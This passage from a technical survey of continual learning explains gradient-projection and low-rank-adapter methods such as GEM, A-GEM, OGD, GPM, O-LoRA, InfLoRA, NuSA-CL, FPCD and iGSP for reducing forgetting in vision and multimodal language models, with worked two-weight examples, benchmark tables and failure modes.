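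3. Sort the questions by skill, such as counting or reading text. At the end of each stage, store the mean and variance of the wave strengths for each skill, then delete the data.
4. In later stages, penalise questions whose wave strengths differ from the stored values for the same skill. A strength of 0.6 costs 4 units if the stored mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.1, because it is two standard deviations away.

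The penalty shrinks when a map is unlike all the stored ones, since the new task may need a different kind of map. Another term keeps the match between images and questions close to that of the original pretrained model. ASR therefore needs the pretrained model for reference, but not a copy of the model from the previous stage.

On CoIN, ASR raised LLaVA-1.5's final average from 49.3 with plain LoRA to 61.4, and joint training reached 64.5. On the ten VQAv2 tasks, the final average was 52.0 and average forgetting was 2.4. These CoIN figures aren't comparable with RCL's, where plain LoRA scores only 28.74.

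Most of the gain on CoIN does not depend on the attention penalty. The final average was still 59.0 without it and 60.7 without the term that refers to the original model. Either term alone therefore appears to give nearly all of the gain, unless some other difference from the plain LoRA run explains it. A run with neither term would distinguish these explanations, but the ablations remove only one term at a time. Penalising changes in the raw attention maps, without the Fourier step, gave 59.5, barely better than no attention penalty.

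Like LwF, ASR can apply its penalty only to the new task's inputs. If no later stage includes counting questions, for example, the stored values for counting have almost no effect on training.

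## Projecting updates away from directions that old tasks use

Projection methods leave the new task's loss unchanged and modify the update step, whereas EWC and LwF add a term to the loss, so that training compromises between old and new tasks. Projection methods compute the gradient, remove the part that would disturb old tasks, and update the weights with the rest. To identify the part to remove, they need some record of the old tasks, which can be a set of examples, the gradients of old outputs, or the directions that old inputs occupy in each layer.

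### Correcting the gradient with stored examples: GEM and A-GEM

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced a method, GEM, that keeps a few examples of every old task and uses them to check each training step. (Backward transfer also comes from their paper, which divides by T − 1.) At every step GEM computes the gradient g of the new task's loss, and for each old task k the gradient g_k of the loss on that task's stored examples. A small step against g raises the loss on task k if the dot product g·g_k is negative, which means that the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. GEM then replaces g with the closest vector g̃ that has no such conflict:

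minimise ½‖g − g̃‖² subject to g̃·g_k ≥ 0 for every old task k

As written, this problem has one unknown per weight, but Lopez-Paz and Ranzato solve an equivalent one with one unknown per old task, which takes almost no time. The main burden is computing a gradient for every old task at every step and holding them all in memory. For a model with 7 billion trainable weights at two bytes each, one gradient takes 14 gigabytes, so the last of eight stages would need 98 gigabytes for the seven old tasks' gradients alone.

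Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, reduced the constraints to one. A-GEM (averaged GEM) draws a random batch from all the stored examples and computes a single reference gradient, g_ref. If g·g_ref is negative, it uses

g̃ = g − (g·g_ref / g_ref·g_ref) g_ref

Suppose g = (1, −2) and g_ref = (1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 an uncorrected step would raise the old loss by about 0.1. The dot product of g_ref with itself is 2, so A-GEM adds half of g_ref to g and gets (1.5, −1.5). This is at right angles to g_ref, so a small step along it leaves the old loss almost unchanged.

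A-GEM's single constraint on the average gradient protects individual tasks less than GEM's separate constraint for each task. If two old tasks have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5). A new gradient of (3, −1) has a positive dot product with that average, so A-GEM leaves it unchanged and the second task's loss goes up. GEM would change it to (3, 0). But GEM sometimes blocks a step that would lower the average old loss because the step would harm a single task. Chaudhry and colleagues compared the methods on sequences of 20 image-classification tasks, using three to tune hyperparameters and 17 for the test. GEM and A-GEM reached similar average accuracy, but A-GEM ran about 100 times faster and used about a tenth of the memory. As tasks accumulated, GEM had to correct the gradient at almost every step.

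Both methods permit steps that lower the old loss, so old tasks can improve. On 20 tasks of rotated handwritten digits, with a single pass over the data, GEM had a backward transfer of +5 points. Its final accuracy was 86%, compared with 53% for plain sequential training.

In the two-weight example, A-GEM fails to protect task A on the first step. The starting weights (1, 1) solve A exactly (input (1, 1), target 2), so the gradient of A's loss is zero and A-GEM has nothing to compare the new gradient with. Training on B (input (1, 0), target 0) therefore takes one uncorrected step, to (0.8, 1) at a learning rate of 0.1. A's output is now 1.8 and its loss gradient is (−0.4, −0.4). From then on A-GEM corrects every step and holds w1 + w2 at 1.8, so training ends at (0, 1.8). It prevents further damage but doesn't repair the damage from the first step. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato added a constant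 to the correction to favour steps that lower the old losses, which would help here.

### Why replay gets more from the same examples

A simple way to use stored examples from old tasks is to mix them into training, which is called replay. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rejected this because they expected the model to overfit to so few examples. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019) tested this expectation and found that plain replay from a very small memory beat methods designed for continual learning. Repeated training on the same few examples did not harm performance on the old tasks' test data, apparently because the new task's data acts as a regulariser. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, cite a 2021 experiment as evidence against this finding, while Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*,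 cite the same experiment in its favour.

On multimodal models, replay did better. He and colleagues ran A-GEM and replay on their two sequences of image-and-text tasks, storing 1% of each old dataset for both:

| Method | BLIP2, final average | BLIP2, forgetting | InstructBLIP, final average | InstructBLIP, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 45.56 | 49.22 | 59.25 | 21.09 |
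| A-GEM | 77.60 | 9.00 | 68.34 | 11.26 |
| Replay | 80.94 | 4.79 | 71.99 | 6.97 |

A-GEM achieved 91% of replay's improvement over sequential fine-tuning when training started from BLIP2 and 71% when it started from InstructBLIP. It trailed replay after every stage of both sequences. From InstructBLIP it also finished slightly below EWC, which stores no examples. These are single runs, but replay also beat A-GEM in tests on image classifiers. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) reports four comparisons with equal memory, and replay won by 2 to 8 points in all four.

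Hess and colleagues' explanation is that GEM uses its stored examples only to limit its update steps and never trains on them. In the two-weight example, replaying A's single example while training on B brings the weights to (0, 2), which solves both tasks, while A-GEM stops at (0, 1.8).

They then ran preregistered experiments to test whether projection could improve replay, training on a mixture of new and stored examples and also applying the GEM or A-GEM correction to each step. Adding A-GEM made no significant difference on any of four benchmarks. In one setting it never corrected a step, presumably because the mixed gradient already accounts for the old tasks. Adding GEM raised final accuracy on rotated digits from 91.9% to 93.7%, but cut it from 48.6% to 23.9% on a sequence of small photographs.

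Replay and A-GEM also need about the same amount of compute, since each needs a gradient on old examples at every step. A team that is allowed to keep examples therefore has little reason to choose A-GEM. Projection is more useful when a team can't keep any.

### Storing the gradients of old outputs: OGD

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) replaced the stored examples with stored gradients. Its method, OGD, uses the gradient of the model's output rather than of its loss. The loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the error, so it is close to zero on any example that the model fits well, as on task A above. The output gradient for A is still (1, 1), the direction in which changing the weights affects A's output most.

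At the end of each stage, OGD computes the output gradient for a sample of the task's examples. It subtracts from each one the parts that lie along directions already stored, and stores the remainder. This leaves a set of mutually perpendicular vectors v₁, v₂ and so on. In later stages it changes every gradient g to

g̃ = g − Σᵢ (g·vᵢ / vᵢ·vᵢ) vᵢ

The projected gradient g̃ is perpendicular to every stored direction, so a small step along it leaves the old outputs almost unchanged. If g̃ isn't zero, a small enough step also reduces the new task's loss, because g·g̃ equals ‖g̃‖², which is positive.

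A classifier has one output score per class, and storing a gradient for each would be wasteful. Farajtabar and colleagues stored only the gradient of the correct class's score, which worked slightly better than the alternatives. They found little benefit from storing more than 200 gradients per task. The equivalent in a language model is the gradient of the correct token's score at each position, so a 20-token answer could give 20 gradients.

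Storage makes this impractical for a large model. Each stored gradient has one entry per trainable weight, so 200 gradients for 7 billion weights take 2.8 terabytes, and every task adds another 200. *SketchOGD* (Min, Wright and colleagues, 2023) keeps the storage fixed by compressing the gradients as they arrive. Its simplest version keeps k running columns and adds each new gradient to every column, multiplied by a different random number each time. Together, the columns span roughly the same space as the original gradients. Even then, 100 columns for a 7-billion-weight model would take 1.4 terabytes.

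OGD's guarantee holds only near the weights at which it computed the gradients, because a network's output gradients change as its weights move. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates hurt, and used 0.001. They trained a small network on five tasks of handwritten digits, each with its own shuffling of the pixels. After the fifth task, accuracy on the first was 79.5% for OGD, 85.5% for A-GEM, 64.5% for EWC and 60.6% for plain training. OGD's average accuracy over all five tasks was one percentage point below A-GEM's, and OGD stored no raw examples.

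### Storing the directions of old inputs: GPM and null-space methods

A linear layer has a property that makes the record far smaller. Let the layer compute z = Wx for an input x. The loss depends on W only through z, so by the chain rule the derivative with respect to the entry Wᵢⱼ is δᵢxⱼ, where δᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to zᵢ. For the whole matrix,

gradient with respect to W = δxᵀ

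Every row of this gradient is a multiple of the input x. Over a batch of examples the gradients add up, so each row is a weighted sum of the batch's inputs. Training can therefore change the rows of W only within the span of the layer's inputs.

Now let the columns of a matrix M be perpendicular unit vectors that span all the old inputs to this layer. Subtract from a new gradient G the part that lies in that span:

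G̃ = G − GMMᵀ

Any old input x is a combination of M's columns, so x = Mc for some c. Because MᵀM is the identity,

G̃x = GMc − GM(MᵀM)c = GMc − GMc = 0

A step of any size along G̃ therefore leaves the layer's response to every old input unchanged. If the first layer's responses to old inputs are unchanged, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, so its responses are unchanged too, and so on to the output. This guarantee is exact, whereas OGD's is approximate and holds only for small steps, but it requires that M spans all the old inputs and that every trainable part of the network is frozen or projected. That includes biases and normalisation layers. Saha and colleagues used layers without biases and fixed the normalisation parameters after the first task.

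M is also small, since it stores one vector of the layer's input width for each direction, however many rows W has. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, 500 directions take about 2 million numbers. M can hold at most 4,096 directions, or 16.8 million numbers, which is the size of W.

Saha and colleagues turned this into a method called gradient projection memory, or GPM. The steps are:

1. Train on the first task without any constraint.
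2. Run a small sample of the task's examples through the trained model (they used 100 to 300) and collect each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix R.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of R. This gives a list of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the inputs lies along each, and a singular value that measures the amount.
4. Keep the leading directions until their squared singular values add up to a chosen share, the threshold, of the total. Store them as M and delete the inputs.
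5. On the next task, replace every layer's gradient G with G − GMMᵀ before the step.
6. After that task, collect its inputs in the same way and subtract the part that M already covers. Decompose the remainder, add new directions until M covers the chosen share, and return to step 5.

Suppose the singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 0.2. Their squares are 100, 25, 1 and 0.04, which total 126.04. The first direction accounts for 79.3% of the total, the first two for 99.2% and the first three for 99.97%, so a threshold of 0.97 keeps two directions and a threshold of 0.999 keeps three. Saha and colleagues used thresholds between 0.95 and 1, and in some experiments raised the threshold slightly with each task.

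For a multimodal model, a team should also run steps 2 to 4 on the base model before the first stage, as with EWC. Each token and image feature adds its own column to a layer's input matrix, so a hundred examples can produce tens of thousands of columns. It is more efficient to add up the products xxᵀ as the inputs arrive and find the eigenvectors of the sum. These are the same directions that an SVD of the full matrix would give, and their eigenvalues are the squared singular values.

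Some methods closely related to GPM store the complement of M, which is the null space of the old inputs, and project updates into it. Orthogonal weight modification, an earlier method, recalculates its projection at every training step, which slows training. Peng and colleagues show that for linear regression all of these methods, and OGD, use the same update and differ mainly in how they approximate and store the projection. If some set of weights solves all the tasks, the update converges to such a set.

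Saha and colleagues compared GPM with other methods on image classifiers. These are the final averages over five runs:

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | miniImageNet, 20 tasks | Five different datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 68.80 | 52.01 | 88.64 |
| A-GEM | 63.98 | 57.24 | 84.04 |
| Replay | 71.73 | 58.94 | 88.31 |
| GPM | 72.48 | 60.41 | 91.22 |
| Joint training | 79.58 | 69.46 | 91.54 |

GPM forgot almost nothing, with a backward transfer between 0 and −1 point. It still scored 7 to 9 points below joint training on the first two sequences, so it must have learned the tasks less well. Training on the CIFAR-100 sequence took 770 seconds with GPM, 1,147 with replay and 1,352 with EWC, because GPM computes its projections only once per task.

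These networks had a separate output layer for each task, and the tester told the model which one to use. A language model is more like the network in another experiment by Saha and colleagues, which learned the ten digits one class at a time with one shared output layer. GPM reached 70.67% accuracy with a backward transfer of −26 points. EWC scored 10%, the same as guessing, and a method that generates its own replay data scored 81.80%. Saha and colleagues concluded that some form of replay is probably unavoidable in that setting.

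### The two-weight example and the price of protection

In the running example the weights form a single row, W = (w1, w2), and A's input is (1, 1). GPM stores one direction, (1, 1) divided by its length √2. B's gradient is (2·w1, 0), and removing the part along (1, 1) leaves (w1, −w1), which is (1, −1) at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1 the weights move from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.1), then to (0.81, 1.19), and so on towards (0, 2). A's output stays at 2 while B's falls from 1 towards 0. OGD takes the same path, because in a linear model with one output the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input.

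| Defence | Final weights | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal EWC or LwF, λ = 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A-GEM, learning rate 0.1 | (0, 1.8) | 1.8 | 0 |
| OGD or GPM | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

Projection finds the same solution as joint training, with no penalty strength to tune. The increase in w2 comes entirely from the projection, and fitting B's data does not require it.

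However, this protection leaves the model unable to learn a third task. After B's stage, GPM adds B's input to its record. The part of (1, 0) outside the stored direction is (0.5, −0.5), and together the two directions span the whole plane, so the projection now turns every gradient into zero. If the third task has input (0, 1) and target 0, the model's output on it stays at 2. Joint training on all three tasks would end at weights (0.67, 0.67) and miss each target by 0.67, whereas projection leaves no error on the two old tasks and an error of 2 on the new one.

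### Four ways projection fails

#### Old and new inputs overlap

If a new task's inputs lie almost entirely in the directions that old tasks use, little of the gradient remains after projection. Suppose the new input is (1, 0.9) instead of (1, 0). Only (0.05, −0.05) of it lies outside the direction (1, 1). At a learning rate of 0.1, plain training would remove 36% of the error at each step, but projected training removes 0.1%. Projected training also has to move the weights by (−10, 10) to lower the new output by 1.

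A move this large is risky for old inputs that M describes only approximately. For example, the old input (1, 1.05) is nearly parallel to the stored direction, yet its output changes by 0.5. A threshold below 1 discards these small deviations.

A new task cannot be learned at all when its inputs are identical to an old task's. If a second task has A's input (1, 1) but a target of 0, the weights never move. Peng and colleagues give this as a basic failure of all such methods. Something similar could happen in a sequence like CoIN, where six of the eight tasks use the same request for a word or phrase, so the inputs those words produce are old inputs for every later task. Hess and colleagues also note that orthogonal projection struggles or breaks down when tasks' inputs overlap substantially.

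GEM's looser condition has less of this problem, because it blocks only the steps that would raise an old loss. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues, 2026) projects only some steps. It compares each new gradient with a sample of old ones and accepts the step, projects it or discards it, depending on the highest similarity. But a gradient that is very similar to one old gradient can still conflict with another, so an accepted step may still raise an old loss.

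#### The space fills up

A layer has only as many directions as its input has entries, and each task uses some of them. By the end of Saha and colleagues' sequence of five unrelated datasets, GPM was blocking updates in 78% of the gradient space. On ten tasks of shuffled digits, the second layer had 100 directions. The first task used 60, the second used 22 more, and none were left after the sixth, so that layer did not change during the last four tasks. Similar tasks share directions, so they fill the space more slowly.

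Singh and colleagues' results with OGD show what loss of plasticity looks like in the scores. They split the ten digits into five tasks and trained a small network on them in turn:

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.4 | 75.9 | 47.4 | 97.0 | 91.0 |
| OGD | 99.9 | 68.0 | 54.6 | 74.7 | 42.7 |

OGD kept the first task perfectly but scored less than half as much as plain training on the last one, and its average was 68.0 against 75.7 for plain training. Training lasted only two passes per task, so slow learning under projection may explain the low last-task score as much as a shortage of directions does. A team using projection should track the score on each task right after it is learned, as well as backward transfer and the share of directions M occupies in every layer.

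Lowering the threshold frees directions but increases forgetting. A multimodal model's layers are much wider than these, but the inputs needed to protect general conversation are far more varied than digits, so it is hard to predict how soon the layers would run out of free directions.

#### Activations drift in deep networks

The proof for a whole network requires every layer to receive its old inputs unchanged. With a threshold below 1, the first layer's responses shift slightly. The second layer then receives inputs that differ from those in its record, so its responses shift too, and the error can grow with depth. Saha and colleagues measured these shifts by multiplying the change in a layer's weights by an old task's inputs. A higher threshold made the shifts smaller, reduced forgetting and raised average accuracy.

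The sample in step 2 can cause the same trouble if it misses some kinds of old input, and so can any part of the model that trains without projection. If a team projects the language model's updates but lets the connector train freely, old pictures will produce different image features, and the stored directions will no longer describe them. Gao and colleagues found that the connector's outputs for the earliest tasks' pictures drifted this way during plain tuning. OGD has a similar problem because the gradients it stored at the end of a stage become less accurate with every later step.

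#### The optimiser leaves the allowed directions

Everything so far assumes plain gradient descent, which moves the weights exactly along the projected gradient. Saha and colleagues trained all their models that way. Most teams tune large models with Adam or AdamW, which divide each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradients and so change the direction of the update.

Adam can change old outputs even when the projection is perfect, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. Suppose the old input is (1, 2) and the projected gradient is (0.4, −0.2). Their dot product is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so a plain gradient step would not change the old output. Adam's first step divides each gradient by its own magnitude, so both weights take steps of the same size. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change by (−0.1, 0.1) and the old output changes by −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. Over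 thousands of steps, these errors can add up to substantial forgetting.

The remedy is to project the optimiser's final update instead of the gradient. In the example, Adam's update of (−0.1, 0.1) has a dot product of 0.1 with (1, 2), whose squared length is 5. Subtracting 0.02 times (1, 2) gives (−0.12, 0.06), which changes the old output by −0.12 + 0.12 = 0. In SketchOGD, any optimiser can compute a step Δw, and the algorithm then applies (I − BBᵀ)Δw, where B holds the stored directions. Applying this to GPM means replacing each layer's update ΔW with ΔW − ΔWMMᵀ.

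Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, causes a similar error. At (0, 2), a total decay of 1% lowers A's output from 2 to 1.98. Switching decay off, or including it in the update before projecting, avoids this. Momentum is safe if it averages only gradients projected with the same M, but an average carried over from the previous stage may contain directions that are now forbidden. Projecting the finished update removes those directions too. Clipping the gradient's overall length is harmless because it multiplies every entry by the same number.

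Multiplying each layer's total weight change by M after a few hundred steps will catch mistakes in any of this. The product should be zero apart from rounding. If it isn't, some part of the optimiser is moving the weights outside the allowed directions. This test applies to full weight matrices, while O-LoRA and InfLoRA adapt the projection to LoRA's thin matrices.

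## Projection in low-rank adapters and in the connector

A LoRA update AB changes a layer's output for an input x by A(Bx), where B maps x to r numbers and A maps those numbers to a change in the output. The update therefore doesn't change the output for an old task's input x if Bx = 0. O-LoRA, the method of this kind most often used in comparisons, restricts A rather than B.

### O-LoRA

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, start a new pair of matrices for every task and freeze all the earlier pairs. The columns of A are the directions in which an adapter can change the layer's output. While the pair for task t trains, the loss includes

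λ Σᵢ<ₜ ‖AᵢᵀAₜ‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared dot products between each column of the new adapter's A matrix and each column of every old one, and it is zero when the new columns are all perpendicular to the old ones. At inference, the model adds up all the adapters, so nobody has to identify which task a question belongs to. The method stores no old examples or gradients, because Wang and colleagues assume that the old A matrices already describe the directions that mattered to old tasks.

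The penalty is soft, so training can leave some overlap if that lowers the loss on the new task. Even when the penalty is exactly zero, the new adapter can still change the layer's output on old inputs. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. The old adapter changes only the first output and the new one only the second, so their A columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the penalty is zero. If the new adapter has B = (−1, 0), it changes the second output by −1 for the old input (1, 1). The old adapter's contribution is intact, but the layer's output on the old task has changed, so every later layer receives different inputs.

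O-LoRA also keeps no record of what the base model could do before the first adapter. In the two-weight example, the starting weights (1, 1) already solve task A, so task A has no adapter to restrict the one trained for task B. Training on task B moves w1 to 0, and nothing moves w2 towards 2, the value that task A then requires.

*Brainstacks* (Abu Ayyash, 2026) uses a stricter version that has the same gap. It tunes text models on one field after another and removes from each new adapter's output any component along the 64 main output directions of the frozen adapters. The losses on earlier fields still rise when all the adapters are active together. The paper attributes this to the accumulated size of the adapters' outputs and adds a router that switches some of them off. The losses would also rise if the adapters responded to old inputs in new directions.

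The matrix that O-LoRA penalizes is easy to misidentify. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the penalty as acting on B, the input side, but code that follows Hu and colleagues' notation swaps the letters A and B. A penalty on the input side comes closer to protecting old inputs, although the few directions in an old B cover only part of them.

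Wang and colleagues tested O-LoRA on T5-large, a text model, with sequences of 5 and 15 text tasks. Each average covers three task orders:

| Method | 5 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter trained through all tasks | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| New adapter per task, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| Joint training | 80.0 | 76.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from starting a new adapter for each task and freezing the old ones, as in the merged LoRA baseline that did well on the five domains. The penalty itself adds 9.4 points on the short sequence and 8.4 on the long one.

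They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. After tuning on general instructions, LLaMA-7B scored 37.5%. After further tuning on the five text tasks, it scored 33.6% with O-LoRA, 28.6% with new adapters and no penalty, and 23.3% with a single adapter.

O-LoRA's results on LLaVA-1.5 are mixed. In MCITlib, it beat plain LoRA by only 2.5 points on the five domains. On CoIN, *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* reports a final average of 56.65 for O-LoRA, with 66.33 on locating objects but 12.38 on ImageNet. Keeping the adapters' outputs apart evidently did not protect the ImageNet classes.

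### InfLoRA

Liang and Li (2024), in *InfLoRA*, restrict the input side. They choose B before a stage begins, freeze it, and train only A. Every change to the weights then lies in the directions given by B's rows, so the choice of B decides what training can affect. For each layer the steps are:

1. Run the new task's examples through the model and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix H.
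2. Remove the part of H that lies along the stored directions of old inputs, M, which leaves H − MMᵀH.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of the result and use its r leading directions as the rows of B.
4. Start A at zero and train it alone.
5. After the stage, add AB to the weights and add the new task's input directions to M.

The rows of B are perpendicular to every direction in M, so Bx = 0 for any input x from an earlier task that lies in the span of those directions. Adam and weight decay can change only A, so the update ABx stays zero for these inputs throughout training. InfLoRA therefore avoids one problem with gradient projection (GPM), where Adam can move the weights out of the allowed directions after the projection.

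In the two-weight example, M holds the direction (1, 1) and the new input is (1, 0). Removing the old direction from the new input leaves (0.5, −0.5), so B points along (1, −1). Training the matrix A then moves the weights from (1, 1) to (0, 2), the solution to both tasks. This works only if task A's input was recorded first. Liang and Li start with an empty M, which leaves the base model's abilities unprotected during the first stage.

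The team must store M, or the directions outside it if there are fewer of those. A layer with 4,096 inputs therefore needs at most 2,048 stored directions, or 8.4 million numbers. The free space still shrinks with every task, as in GPM.

Liang and Li tested InfLoRA on an image classifier, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They split the 200 classes of ImageNet-R into 10 or 20 tasks and compared four ways of choosing B:

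| Choice of B | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.38 | 56.17 |
| Main directions of the new inputs | 57.91 | 40.73 |
| Random, with old directions removed | 74.61 | 68.79 |
| New inputs, with old directions removed (InfLoRA) | 75.65 | 71.01 |

Sequential tuning ended at 46.07 on the 10-task sequence, and joint training at 81.14. Removing the directions that old tasks used gave most of the benefit. Concentrating on the new task's inputs added only 1 to 2 points, and without the removal it did more harm than a random B. Evidently, the old pictures also used the directions that the new pictures use most.

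### Free directions from the model's own weights

InfLoRA needs a record of old inputs. Jo and Kim (2025), in *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models*, do without one and look for unused room in the weights. Their method, NuSA-CL, takes the singular value decomposition of each attention matrix before every stage. The largest singular values belong to the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. NuSA-CL sets aside the leading directions that hold 95% of the total squared singular values and trains inside the remainder:

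ΔW = UₙMVₙᵀ

The columns of Uₙ and Vₙ are up to 128 of the weak output and input directions, respectively, and both matrices stay frozen. Training updates only the small square matrix M, which starts at zero and is unrelated to GPM's M. After each stage, NuSA-CL adds ΔW to the weights and repeats the decomposition for the next task.

Jo and Kim prove a bound on the overlap between ΔW and the existing weights. They describe the bound as a local stability condition, and it doesn't guarantee that old outputs stay the same. In the two-weight model, for example, the weights (2, 0) also solve task A, since 2 + 0 = 2. Their only strong direction is (1, 0), so (0, 1) looks unused, but task A's input is (1, 1), so raising w2 by 0.5 raises A's output by 0.5. Whether a direction is safe to change depends on the old inputs, and the weights give only indirect information about those inputs.

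The test model was CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. It classifies a picture by finding the class name whose vector is closest to the picture's. The task sequence, MTIL, consists of 11 image-classification datasets, including aircraft, flowers, satellite pictures and handwritten digits. NuSA-CL ended at an average accuracy of 82.8%, against 79.9% for plain LoRA and 83.6% for InfLoRA. With only five training examples per class, NuSA-CL was slightly ahead, at 75.4% against 72.2% for LoRA and 74.8% for InfLoRA. It trained 1.5 million weights, against 15.7 million for LoRA, and preparing the directions took under a minute, against about 81 minutes for InfLoRA.

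When Jo and Kim let the directions Uₙ and Vₙ train as well instead of freezing them, final accuracy fell from 82.8% to 77.3%, below plain LoRA. Starting from the weakest directions also reduced forgetting. In a separate comparison at rank 128, a task's score fell by an average of 2.57 points between the end of its own stage and the end of the sequence, compared with 4.44 points when training began from the strongest directions and 4.57 from random ones.

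Jo and Kim also argue that the free space lasts. In the fullest layer, which has 768 inputs, about 321 directions were weak at the start and about 314 were still weak after ten tasks. This small drop is reassuring about capacity, but if what a stage learned remains weak enough to count as unused space, later stages can overwrite it.

### Summed statistics of old inputs

In *Stabilizing the Modality Gap*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) build their projection from a running sum instead of the inputs, using the shortcut already described for GPM. Their method, FPCD, was called GNSP in an earlier version.

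After each task, FPCD computes XᵀX for every trained layer, where the rows of X are the layer's inputs. It divides this matrix by its overall magnitude, so that no task dominates, and adds the result to a running total. A direction that no task used has an eigenvalue of zero in the total, and the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues are the directions that old tasks used least. FPCD projects the new gradients onto these eigenvectors. The memory needed for the total doesn't grow with the number of tasks, and was 462 MiB for the 12 layers Peng, Liu and colleagues trained in CLIP's image encoder. Because the matrix is symmetric, an eigendecomposition can replace the general singular value decomposition, which made this step five to nine times faster.

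Almost no eigenvalue is exactly zero in practice, so FPCD frees the directions with the smallest eigenvalues until they account for 15% of the eigenvalue total. This limit is looser than GPM's, which left at most 5% of the old inputs' energy unprotected. Peng, Liu and colleagues note that saving the sum instead of the inputs can also blur the directions that mattered to a single task.

Projection cannot protect what CLIP learned in pretraining, because the pretraining data is missing from the sums. FPCD therefore adds distillation from the original CLIP on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. With the MTIL datasets in a random order, the ablation gave:

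| Version | Final accuracy | Accuracy on datasets not yet trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 80.7 | 64.0 |
| Projection only | 86.5 | 61.3 |
| Both | 87.6 | 65.2 |
| CLIP without tuning | 65.3 | 65.4 |

Adding projection to distillation raised final accuracy by 6.9 points. Projection did little for CLIP's general ability, which distillation restored almost completely. The ablation does not include a run without projection or distillation at the same very low learning rate of 1e-6, so we don't know how much of the 86.5 plain tuning would have reached.

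### A soft version with shared adapters

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *iGSP*, avoid computing any directions. Their model holds a pool of small LoRA adapters, called experts, and a router for each task that decides how much each expert contributes. A new task proceeds in two halves. In the first half, iGSP adds a candidate expert to each layer and penalises changes to it in proportion to how much the router uses it. By their derivation, this multiplies the candidate's update by

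1 / (1 + 2ηλnπ)

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the penalty, n the number of experts that are changing and π the router's probability for the candidate. If 2ηλn is 10 and π is 0.4, the candidate learns at a fifth of its normal speed. This pushes the new task to rely on old experts where they suffice. iGSP then deletes candidates with a probability below 0.1, freezes the router, removes the penalty and trains the remaining new experts.

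Cui and colleagues interpret the shrinking factor as a soft projection onto the space of the old experts. This interpretation is loose because the factor makes an update smaller without changing its direction within the expert, so it doesn't remove the parts that would disturb old inputs. Their derivation also lets the old experts change freely, while their procedure freezes them. This freezing protects old tasks, together with a step that selects a router by comparing each test picture and its labels with stored task averages. The penalty mainly saves parameters by encouraging reuse.

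With the MTIL tasks in alphabetical order, iGSP ended at 86.7%, compared with 86.2% for the best method it was compared with. In random order, the scores were 87.1% and 85.6%. iGSP also trained 42.7% fewer weights on average than the leading earlier methods.

These scores can be set beside those of the other methods in alphabetical order:

| Method | Kept for later stages | Unseen datasets | Final accuracy |
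|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| Plain LoRA | Nothing | 63.9 | 79.9 |
| NuSA-CL | Nothing | 68.6 | 82.8 |
| InfLoRA | Directions of old inputs | 66.2 | 83.6 |
| FPCD | Sums of old inputs, original CLIP, 1,000 pictures | 68.9 | 86.5 |
| iGSP | All experts and routers, task averages | 69.9 | 86.7 |

The LoRA and InfLoRA rows come from Jo and Kim's reimplementation. The FPCD and iGSP rows come from the papers on those methods, which used different training settings, so a difference of a few points between rows from different papers is weak evidence that one method is better. Separate copies of CLIP, each tuned on one dataset, averaged 89.2%.

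### From CLIP to models that write answers

NuSA-CL, FPCD and iGSP have so far been tested on CLIP, which picks from a list of class names instead of writing an answer. Each name is placed in a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". MTIL therefore contains none of the format errors, such as replying with a box when the question calls for a letter, that made up much of the forgetting on CoIN.

LLaVA's 7-billion-weight language model also has larger attention matrices, 4,096 wide compared with 512 or 768 for CLIP in these tests. The sums that FPCD stores grow with the square of the width. Storing one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix for each of the language model's 32 layers takes 2.1 gigabytes at four bytes per number, which is still manageable. It is less clear whether the free space remains large enough when the old inputs include long answers and general conversation as well as photographs.

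These methods also train parts that LLaVA-type models usually keep frozen. Jo and Kim, for example, present NuSA-CL as a way to update the image encoder. Peng, Liu and colleagues suggest the connector and selected language-model layers as future targets. Some later work has moved in this direction, such as *Octopus* (2026), which applies gradient orthogonalisation without stored history to multimodal language models.

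### Projecting the connector's gradients

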